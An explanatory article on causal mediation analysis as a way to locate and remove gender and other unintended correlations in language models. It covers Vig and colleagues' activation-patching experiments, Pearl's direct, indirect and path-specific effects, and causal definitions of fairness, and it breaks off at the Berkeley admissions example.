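# Causal mediation analysis for finding and removing the unintended correlations behind bias in language models

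## Bias, unintended correlations and the parts of a language model

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of one thing on another into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. In the standard illustration, a drug acts on an illness but also gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the illness too. A doctor may want to know how much of the outcome came through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models, with parts of the model as the intermediate steps and gender stereotypes as the effect to explain. If a stereotype reaches the output through a few identifiable parts, an engineer could in principle weaken those parts and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

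### How text turns into preferences

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Training favors any pattern that improves these predictions, whether it comes from grammar or from who has historically held which jobs. If "she" appears near "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model that learns this correlation will predict the text better.

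Vig and colleagues used the prompt "The nurse said that". Nothing in the prompt favours "he" or "she" as the next word, but a model with the stereotype that nurses are women gives "she" a higher probability. They measured this bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. A value of 1 means the two pronouns are equally likely, and a value below 1 means the stereotypical pronoun is more likely.

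GPT-2, their main test subject, dates from 2019, but later models show the same pattern. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that almost all of the 22 models it covers overproduced "she" for jobs stereotyped as female when completing neutral sentences about occupations, while "he" dominated for jobs stereotyped as male. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) found that pronouns matched the real gender make-up of occupations most closely when models completed sentences. When they asked the models for names of people in those jobs, the split was more balanced. The type of prompt affected the results more than the choice of model did, so a low bias score on one type of prompt is weak evidence of a low score on another.

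The claim that the training text causes a model's bias needs its own evidence, and two papers provide some. Because the exact text each model had seen and its order were known, *Pythia* (2023) could repeat the last 7% or 21% of training with the gendered pronouns swapped. Measured bias fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which also had more of it to begin with. *Rewriting History* (2025) changed only documents that mention stereotyped professions. This also narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and on sentences that defy it.

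### Protected attributes, correlations and proxies

In these examples, gender is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic of a person that should not affect the output in the task at hand. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, tie the term to social groups, including those that anti-discrimination law protects on the basis of age, disability, race, religion or sex. In some tasks, gender should affect the output. After "My sister is a nurse, and yesterday", a model should give "she" a higher probability than "he", and a method that removed all knowledge of gender would make this prediction worse while correcting the other.

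Gallegos and colleagues define *social bias* as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that stems from historical and structural differences in power. They stress that the term is normative. Much technical work assumes an ideal, such as output that ignores group membership, without stating the values behind it, so readers cannot tell what good a lower bias score does.

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, avoided the word "bias" for this reason and wrote about *unintended correlations*. An unintended correlation is a regularity in the training text that a model uses even though it is irrelevant to the task or unfair to rely on. One of their tests uses sentences with a pronoun and two people it could refer to, one of them identified by a job. They checked whether a model's tendency to link "she"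 to a job rises with the share of women who hold that job in US labour statistics, which it should not, because the wording of the sentence settles who is meant. Two versions of a model called ALBERT both had an accuracy of 0.92 on ordinary pronoun resolution, but the correlation with the labour statistics was 0.28 in one and 0.50 in the other, a difference that accuracy tests would not have revealed. The link between nursing and women does exist in the labour market, but a labour market average is still the wrong evidence about who "she" is in a particular sentence.

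Deleting the protected attribute from the input rarely solves the problem, because other features, called *proxies*, carry the same information. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the example of an insurance system that ignores race but sets prices partly by address, which may correlate strongly with race. In text, the most familiar proxy is a name. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) inserted one of 470 first names into biographies that had no names or gendered pronouns, then had models predict the occupation. The models did better when the perceived gender of the name matched the gender stereotype of the job.

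Writing style can also serve as a proxy. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), gender remained strongly recoverable from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting. A small, stable set of word choices revealed gender, including "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented) in one model family. Ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

Proxies are also imprecise, since a name rarely signals only one attribute, according to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), and a model that associates a surname with an elite university does not necessarily favour people who have it. When a model does favour someone, the bias may not follow the stereotype. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models with paired résumés, reports that hiring bias reversed across model generations, with only one model still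 favouring White-coded names.

### Shortcuts that have nothing to do with people

Some unintended correlations involve no social group. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models only checked whether the second sentence reused the words of the first. A model using that rule would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

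MNLI, a standard training set for the task, contained 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence had a negation that the second lacked, so a model could learn an exception for "not" and otherwise keep the rule. McCoy and colleagues then wrote test sentences on which the rule fails. Four models scored below 10% on most of these, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four on the word-overlap cases, scored 0% when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

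The shortcut has since weakened but not disappeared. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several models trained specifically to compare meanings. Each test checked whether a model's internal representation placed an original sentence closer to a paraphrase or to a near copy with a different meaning. The specialised models were almost perfect when the near copy named a different entity, but they struggled when it changed only an attribute such as colour, or who did what to whom.

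A model can rely heavily on word overlap and show little social bias, or the reverse, so success in reducing one is not evidence about the other. But some cases involve both an unintended correlation and social bias. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, imagine a model that refuses a request, which may be because the request is toxic or only because it mentions a demographic group. As long as toxic requests tend to mention such groups, a model that refuses for the first reason behaves like one that refuses for the second.

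To separate such explanations, researchers write *minimal pairs*, which are two texts that differ only in the attribute under study. If the output changes, the changed words caused it. Real pairs don't quite meet this standard. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used 5,083 sentences built from 17 templates and 299 professions. They compared "The nurse said that" with "The man said that", which removes the job as well as the ambiguity about gender. They acknowledge that their pairs treat gender as binary and may not work as well outside English.

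The form of a question can affect a model's answers as much as the demographic details in it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications for hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, but the choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

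### Inside a transformer

A minimal pair shows that a word made a difference but not how the difference travelled through the model. Most current language models share one design, the *transformer*. It cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds its results to what is already there. At any depth, the vector at a given position is therefore a running sum:

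vector after layer *n* = starting vector of the token + all that attention heads in layers 1 to *n* have added + all that feedforward blocks in layers 1 to *n* have added

Specialists call this sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard it as central to the study of mechanisms, because it lets a researcher break the computation into contributions from single parts. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which complicates the picture only slightly.)

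An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give to the tokens it has access to, then adds their contents, weighted accordingly, to the sum. A feedforward block transforms the contents of each position separately. The individual numbers inside the block are called *neurons*. The *activation* of a neuron, or of any other part of the model, is its value on a particular input.

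GPT-2 small, which is often studied, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feedforward block, so it has 144 heads in all. It predicts the next word from the vector at the last position. In "The nurse said that", the last position holds "that", which has no gender. Any tilt towards "she" must come from "nurse", two positions earlier, and only attention heads move information between positions. Chintam and colleagues therefore searched the heads.

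Neurons, heads and whole layers are all *components*, parts of the model that an experimenter can intervene on. Neurons are the easiest to list but often the hardest to interpret. Many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so switching one off may disturb more than the experimenter intended. Researchers therefore also work with learned features, which are directions in activation space that combine many neurons.

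### Information that is present and information that is used

A component carries bias if it is a *mediator*, that is, if it lies on the causal path from the input to the output. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together although neither affects the other. For the nurse prompt the two arrangements look like this:

Head as mediator: "nurse" in the prompt → attention head → "she" in the output

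Prompt as confounder: attention head ← "nurse" in the prompt → "she" in the output

In the lower arrangement, the word "nurse" changes the head's activation and also raises the probability of "she", but through a different path. Someone who only recorded the head and the output over many prompts could find the same correlation in either arrangement. An intervention can distinguish them by changing the head's activation while keeping the prompt the same. The output then changes if the head is a mediator, and otherwise stays the same. Mediation analysis formally defines the size of this change as the indirect effect.

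Reading an attribute off a model's activations has the same problem. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a person's gender, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately constructed such a case. They trained inference models on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict any answer. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a matching model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. When a model of the same type started from random vectors instead, the probe's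 accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%, where chance is 50%. BERT's trouble with swapped subjects and objects looks like another such case, since other experiments suggest that BERT encodes which noun is the subject.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found a similar gap in hiring. They wrote 31 versions of each of 20 résumés, identical except for a section on community work and interests, which in all but one version indicated one of five ethnocultural backgrounds. When asked to name the applicant's background, models were right about 76% of the time, and always right when the cue was explicit. Yet when models scored the résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. This is weak evidence that background has no effect, because most models shortlisted everybody and the scores bunched together. Still, the 76% shows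 only that models can often infer an applicant's background, so it would be a mistake to report it as discrimination.

Research on removing bias has to establish which pathway inside the model carries the influence of the protected attribute, whether weakening that pathway reduces bias, and what remains unproved afterwards. Finding the pathway does not guarantee that weakening it will reduce bias, because transformers often process the same information in several places and another pathway may carry the same influence. An intervention that works on one set of sentences may also fail on another.

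## How mediation analysis divides an effect between pathways

To measure how much of a word's influence passes through one attention head, we need to define what it means for an effect to pass through a component. Epidemiologists developed such a definition long before it was needed for language models. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect on a disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. The usual method was to adjust for the intermediate variable, in the simplest case by comparing exposed and unexposed people who had the same value of it. Robins and Greenland showed that this can give a biased estimate.

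In the drug and aspirin example, suppose the sickest patients take aspirin whether or not they receive the drug. Among the aspirin takers, the untreated patients are mostly very sick, while many of the treated ones take it only because the drug gave them a headache. A doctor who compares these two groups will overrate the drug. Randomising who gets the drug doesn't solve this, because patients still choose whether to take aspirin.

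Robins and Greenland instead had in mind a blocked pathway. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe it as the effect the treatment would have had if something had blocked its effect on the intermediate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adopted the idea in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the source of the definitions Vig and colleagues used. Pearl also defined the indirect effect in its own right, rather than as what is left after subtracting the direct effect from the total. This was harder, because a researcher can shut off an indirect path by holding the mediator fixed, but a direct path has no mediator to hold. In a book published the year before, Pearl had considered the indirect effect "void of operational meaning".

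### Four effects in one notation

A is the treatment, M is the mediator and Y is the outcome. In Pearl's example, A is 1 if the patient gets the drug and 0 if not, M is aspirin intake and Y is recovery. In the nurse example, A is 0 for "The nurse said that" and 1 for "The man said that", M is the activation of one attention head, and Y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".

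The definitions use *potential outcomes*, which are the values a variable would take under conditions that may never occur:

- M(a) is the value of the mediator if the treatment were a.
- Y(a) is the value of the outcome if the treatment were a.
- Y(a, m) is the value of the outcome if the treatment were a and something forced the mediator to the value m.

The *nested counterfactual* Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the treatment is set to a and the mediator is forced to M(a′), the value it would take if the treatment were a′. If a and a′ are the same, forcing the mediator changes nothing, so Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a). If they differ, the treatment and the mediator value come from different conditions. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the recovery of a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

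With E standing for the average over patients (or over texts), the four effects of changing A from 0 to 1 are:

- total effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]
- controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]
- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for a single person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient takes when untreated, which is none. The controlled direct effect is also zero if the doctor fixes the aspirin dose at zero, but not if the doctor fixes it at a level that lets the drug work.

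Whether to use the controlled or the natural direct effect depends on the decision. A doctor thinking of prescribing the same aspirin dose to everybody needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. A manufacturer that wants to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes this effect as what remains after deactivating the arrow from treatment to mediator. To measure the natural indirect effect, the doctor would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. The indirect effect has no controlled version because there is no variable the doctor could hold constant to block the drug's direct effect.

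### When the parts do not add up to the whole

It would be convenient if the direct and indirect effects always summed to the total. A small example shows why they may not. Let the mediator equal the treatment, M = A, and let the outcome be

Y = A + M + 2AM

The last term is an *interaction*, which contributes only when A and M are both 1. The outcome is therefore 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 4 when both are 1.

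| Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 4 − 0 | 4 |
| Controlled direct, M fixed at 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Controlled direct, M fixed at 1 | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 4 − 1 | 3 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 1 − 0 | 1 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 2, half of the total effect. M is held at 0 when calculating the direct effect, and A is held at 0 when calculating the indirect effect, so the interaction term is zero in both. It contributes only to the total effect, where A and M both change.

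Pearl proved an identity that holds whether or not there is an interaction:

total effect (0 to 1) = natural direct effect (0 to 1) − natural indirect effect (1 to 0)

The reverse indirect effect is the change in Y when A stays at 1 but M moves from its treated value to the value it would have without treatment. Here it is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = 1 − 4 = −3. Subtracting it from the direct effect of 1 gives the total effect, 1 − (−3) = 4. This works because Y(1, M(0)) appears in both effects and cancels. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so subtracting the reverse indirect effect is the same as adding the indirect effect. Without the interaction term, the total effect in this example would be 2, the sum of a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1.

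Robins and Greenland called the two versions of each effect *pure* and *total*, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) presents them together. The pure indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect, which is 1 here. The total indirect effect is the reverse indirect effect with its sign changed, which is 3 here. The direct effect also has a pure version of 1 and a total version of 3. The pure version of one effect and the total version of the other always add up to the total effect.

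Later authors tend to use "natural indirect effect" for whichever version they prefer. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) uses the version that equals 3 in this example. Vig and colleagues use the version that equals 1, as does *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024), which pairs it with the larger direct effect so that the two add up to the total effect. Two papers could therefore correctly report different natural indirect effects, 1 and 3, for the same component.

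The two indirect effects have different uses in removing a bias. The pure indirect effect measures how far the mediator could move the output by itself. The total indirect effect measures how much of the change would disappear if the mediator stopped responding to the treatment. In the example, freezing M at 0 removes 3 of the 4 units, which a researcher who measured only the pure indirect effect would not expect.

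In an extreme case, both natural effects are zero even though the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works against the disease without the other. A search that ranked mediators by their pure indirect effect would miss this protein.

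Some statisticians therefore count interaction separately. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* describes a split into four parts: a controlled direct effect, a pure indirect effect, an interaction that depends on the mediator's level without treatment, and an interaction that arises because the treatment changes the mediator. In the example, with M = 0 as the reference level, these parts are 1, 1, 0 and 2, respectively.

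### What estimating the effects in people requires

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) for a patient. To learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, a doctor has to withhold the drug, and then cannot see how the same patient would have done on the drug at the same time. Researchers instead combine averages from different people, which is valid only under certain assumptions. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) set out the standard assumptions in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*.

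Two of the assumptions concern the data. The outcome seen in a person who received a treatment must be that person's potential outcome under it, and every kind of patient must have some chance of having each combination of treatment and mediator value. Another assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that once the researcher has accounted for background variables such as age and severity, no other common cause links treatment and mediator, treatment and outcome, or mediator and outcome. Randomising the drug rules out common causes for the first two pairs but not for mediator and outcome, which was the problem with the sick aspirin takers.

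The last assumption, *cross-world independence*, is that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) among patients with the same background. In the example, once we know a patient's background, knowing how much aspirin they would take without the drug must not help us predict how well they would do on the drug at any fixed aspirin dose.

If all of this holds, a formula gives the average of the nested counterfactual from ordinary data. Leaving out the background variables, it is:

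E[Y(a, M(a′))] = sum over all m of E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a′)

In an invented trial, 20% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients use aspirin. Without aspirin, 30% of the untreated and 40% of the treated recover. With aspirin, 40% of the untreated and 70% of the treated recover. To estimate E[Y(1, M(0))], the researcher weights the recovery rates of the treated by the rate of aspirin use among the untreated, which gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%. Overall, 32% of the untreated recover, so the natural direct effect is 14 percentage points, out of a total effect of 26.

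Much of that precision comes from the cross-world assumption. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives bounds for the direct effect that don't require this assumption when all three variables are binary. For the invented trial, these bounds run from −12 to +28 points, so the sign of the direct effect would be unknown even with a million patients.

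No experiment on people can check the assumption, since it relates two situations that exclude each other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it "fundamentally metaphysical" for this reason. Andrews and Didelez show how it could fail in a seemingly harmless case, where the treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They suppose a gene that slows walking in patients without surgery, by damaging their natural knee joints, and causes bad scarring in patients who have surgery. The gene cannot affect an artificial joint, so it does not confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. But patients who would walk slowly without surgery are more likely to scar badly with it, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are related and the formula gives the wrong answer. Andrews and Didelez know of no gene with exactly these properties, though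 walking speed and scarring both have genetic components.

Statisticians still disagree about how much this matters. In Pearl's models, the assumption follows from a more basic one, that the unlisted influences on each variable are independent of those on the others. Robins and Richardson constructed a process for which such a model gets the natural direct effect wrong but correctly predicts every experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome, so experiments on those variables could never reveal the error.

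*Interventional effects* avoid the cross-world assumption by replacing each person's own M(a′) with a random draw from the mediator values of people with treatment a′. But as Nabi and Benkeser point out, these effects describe what would happen if the distribution of the mediator changed, and may not correspond to any mechanism by which the treatment works.

Another approach is to split the treatment into a part that acts only through the mediator and a part that acts only through other pathways, so that a future trial could give people one part without the other. Nabi and Benkeser think this is reasonable for some vaccines, whose ingredients have separate functions, but more contentious in other cases. Robins and colleagues describe an imagined trial of a drug against river blindness that comes with access to a clinic for treating side effects. Here Y(1, M(0)) is the eyesight of patients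 who have access to the clinic but decide whether to take the drug as they would without it. An experimenter could create this situation by telling patients about the clinic only after they had decided.

### Why a network is an easier patient

Experiments on language models avoid the obstacle that makes most of these assumptions necessary. According to Andrews and Didelez, Robins and Greenland noted that checking the cross-world assumption would require a crossover trial without carryover effects. The experimenter would observe a person under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person under the other condition. This is rarely possible with people but routine with a language model, because the first run does not affect the second. The experimenter can also set the mediator directly, which a crossover trial of the drug alone would not allow.

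For one text and one component, the calculation takes four runs:

1. Run the original text. Record the component's activation, M(0), and the output, Y(0).
2. Run the changed text. Record M(1) and Y(1).
3. Run the changed text again, but hold the component at M(0). The output is Y(1, M(0)).
4. Run the original text again, but replace the component's activation with M(1). The output is Y(0, M(1)).

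Subtracting Y(0) from the outputs of runs 2, 3 and 4 gives the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects, in that order. The last two runs use *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with one recorded on another input. Everything after the patched component is then computed as usual from the new value.

The formula for patients combines the aspirin habits of one group with the recovery rates of another and relies on cross-world independence to justify this. That assumption is unnecessary in a network, because the experimenter can pair each text's own M(0) with the same text's output under the change. Hidden common causes can't interfere either, since the experimenter sets both the text and the component. Vig and colleagues therefore treat each text as a patient who can receive both treatments.

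This only works if the experimenter can intervene inside the model and change the text at will. Fotouhi and colleagues used existing prompts without matched pairs, so the topic of the conversation can influence both the prompt and how toxic the answer is. This confounding requires a statistical adjustment, such as weighting.

### What exact calculation leaves open

Computing an effect exactly doesn't make it the effect of interest. Four choices come before the first run, and each can change the result.

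One way to change the input is to replace "nurse" with "man". In another experiment, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They also tried "person" as a neutral replacement and measured the probability of "they", although this may have included the plural "they". Dobriban mentions the cruder option of adding random noise to a word's internal representation. Noise removes information about the word without putting anything specific in its place. If the word is "nurse", the measured effect therefore reflects all the lost information, including the profession, and not only gender.

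For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used only the attention weights as the mediator and did not patch the contents that a head moves. A head could therefore carry gender information in those contents but show a small indirect effect because its weights barely changed. For neurons, they patched activations only at the position of the profession word, which leaves out whatever the same neurons do at later positions. A mediator can also be a set of components, whose joint effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects because the components interact.

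Vig and colleagues calculate each effect as a proportional change, dividing the ratio of "he" to "she" after the intervention by the ratio before it and subtracting 1. Suppose that the direct path doubles this ratio, the head triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. The direct effect is then 1, the indirect effect 2 and the total effect 5, so the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total. In logarithms they do, since log 2 + log 3 = log 6. A failure to add up may therefore reflect the scale rather than an interaction between the components. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures, including differences in probability, and found the results robust. But all of these measures cover only a few chosen words, so other stereotyped words in the output could change without affecting them.

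The effects are defined as averages over a population, and in a study of a language model the researcher chooses the texts that make up that population. The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates filled with 169 professions, or 2,873 sentences in all. An average over such a set may hide effects that point in opposite directions for different professions. When effects are measured as proportional changes, a few texts can also dominate the average. If nine texts have an effect of 1 and a tenth has an effect of 200, the average is about 21, which is far from the effect for any of the texts. An average over templates also doesn't establish what a component does in ordinary prose.

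### Effects along a single path

A component's indirect effect has another property that is easy to overlook. It includes everything that the patched component causes later layers to do.

Take an attention head H and a feedforward block F in a later layer, with

H = A

F = A + 2H

Y = A + H + F

Changing A from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 5. Four paths make up this total:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
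| A → Y | 1 |
| A → H → Y | 1 |
| A → F → Y | 1 |
| A → H → F → Y | 2 |

To measure the indirect effect of H, the experimenter leaves A at 0 and patches H to 1. F then becomes 2 and Y becomes 3, so the indirect effect of H is 3. This includes both what H adds to the output itself and what it causes F to add. Patching F to its changed value, 3, also gives an indirect effect of 3. The two indirect effects sum to 6, which is more than the total effect, because both include the path that runs through H and then F. This happens even though the system is linear and has no interaction. Ranking components by indirect effect therefore does not divide the bias into shares.

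A *path-specific effect* measures the contribution of chosen paths to an effect. In Pearl's definition, the researcher selects some of the arrows in the causal graph. Each variable passes along the selected arrows the value it takes after the change, and along all the others the value it would have had without the change. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified system. To isolate A → H → Y, the experimenter patches H to 1 but holds F at its original value of 0, which gives an output of 1. To isolate A → H → F → Y, the experimenter first patches H to 1 and records that F becomes 2, then does another run with H left at 0 and only F patched, to 2. The output is 2, which is this path's contribution.

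The last calculation requires H to have two values at once, 1 where F reads it and 0 where the output does. Statisticians call such a variable a *recanting witness*, comparing it to a witness who retracts earlier testimony. Pearl noticed in 2001 that some path-specific effects cannot be estimated in people, even if no variable is hidden, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out which ones in 2005. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that, under Pearl's models and with no hidden variables, a path-specific effect can be estimated if and only if it involves no recanting witness. According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), this means that with two mediators in sequence, researchers can generally estimate the direct path and the path through the second mediator alone, but need stronger assumptions to separate the two paths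 that begin with the first mediator.

Separating the pathways in a network takes only the extra run, and it can change what an engineer decides to edit. An attention head with a large indirect effect may write a gendered signal straight into the output, or it may supply information that a later block turns into a preference for "she". In the second case, stopping the later block from responding to the head would cut the same path without disrupting the head's other functions.

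## Which pathways count as unfair

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through each pathway, but it cannot determine which pathways an engineer should close. Suppose a model rates job applicants, and a third of the gap between men's and women's ratings passes through years of experience. Someone who considers experience a legitimate criterion will leave this pathway open, while someone who thinks employers gave women fewer chances to gain experience may want to close it. Further experiments on the model won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about fairness and not about the measurement.

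Several groups of researchers proposed causal definitions of fairness in 2017 and 2018. They were mostly thinking of systems that score borrowers, students or defendants from tabular data, but the definitions also apply to language models.

### Requiring the same decision

On the strictest view, a protected attribute should not affect a decision by any pathway. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this into a formal condition. A decision about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X everything else observed about the person, and Ŷ(a) the model's decision if the attribute were a. The condition is

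P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual characteristics are x and a. On the right-hand side the attribute changes to a′, and so does everything that depends on it.

To check the condition, a researcher needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved background factors. The researcher infers the person's background factors from the known facts, changes the attribute in the equations, and recomputes the decision.

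Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Only aggression causes accidents. Suppose the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, and U is aggression. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. If A had been 0, X would have been 2, and an insurer that sets prices by X would have charged this driver less. Its prices are therefore unfair, even though it never looks at race. A price based on X − A is the same in both cases, but the insurer has to know the driver's race to remove its influence.

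Kusner and colleagues proved that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute does not affect. Counterfactual fairness is a strict standard. In one of their loan examples, some people lose their jobs because of employers' prejudice, which makes them more likely to default, so even a perfect prediction of who will default is counterfactually unfair.

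### Closing some pathways and leaving others open

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argued that the influence of a protected attribute is often only partly unfair. They define a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. Mathematically, this criterion uses a path-specific effect in which the selected pathways are the unfair ones.

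In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) count the direct path from gender to a hiring decision as unfair but accept a path through characteristics that matter for the job. The unfair part of gender's effect is then the natural direct effect. They see the same idea in a US appeals court's account of employment discrimination, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different and everything else the same. Which other paths are unfair depends on the domain. A physical fitness test may be an acceptable path from gender to a hiring decision in construction, but not in accounting.

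Nobody can list every path in advance, so it matters whether unlisted paths count as fair or unfair by default. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes both defaults. A sceptic treats every path from the protected attribute as a problem unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. Most paths in a language model have no obvious social meaning, so the sceptic and the benevolent observer could reach very different conclusions about the same network.

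Statistics on decisions cannot replace these judgements. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that two causal structures can produce identical data even when only one involves discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser give an invented example in which the raw figures are misleading. An employer hires 6% of men with a criminal conviction and 20% of men without one. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. Nearly all the men in the data have convictions, and nearly all the women don't. Overall, the employer hires 5.95% of people with convictions and 5.15% of people without, which looks like equal treatment. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of people without.

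Once someone has chosen the unfair pathways, there are different ways to remove their effect. Nabi and Shpitser look for the statistical model closest to the real data in which the unfair effect is zero or within preset limits. When deciding about a new person, their method averages over the variables on unfair pathways and so discards that person's own values for them. Chiappa and Gillam subtract only the unfair part. If a badly designed test lowers women's scores by 5 points, a woman who scored 70 gets 75, and one who scored 60 gets 65. This keeps the difference between the two women, but its accuracy depends on the 5-point estimate. Engineers face a similar choice with language models, where replacing a component's activation with its average removes the other information it carries as well as any bias.

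### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard test case is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

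Two hypothetical departments can reproduce the overall figures. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men but only 37.5% of women apply to the first, the overall admission rates are 44% for men and 35% for women. The whole 9-point gap comes through the choice of department, and the direct effect of sex is zero.

| Pathways counted as unfair | Gap along them | Verdict |
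|---|---|---|
| Sex → admission | 0 points | Fair |
| Sex → admission, and sex → department → admission | 9 points | Unfair |

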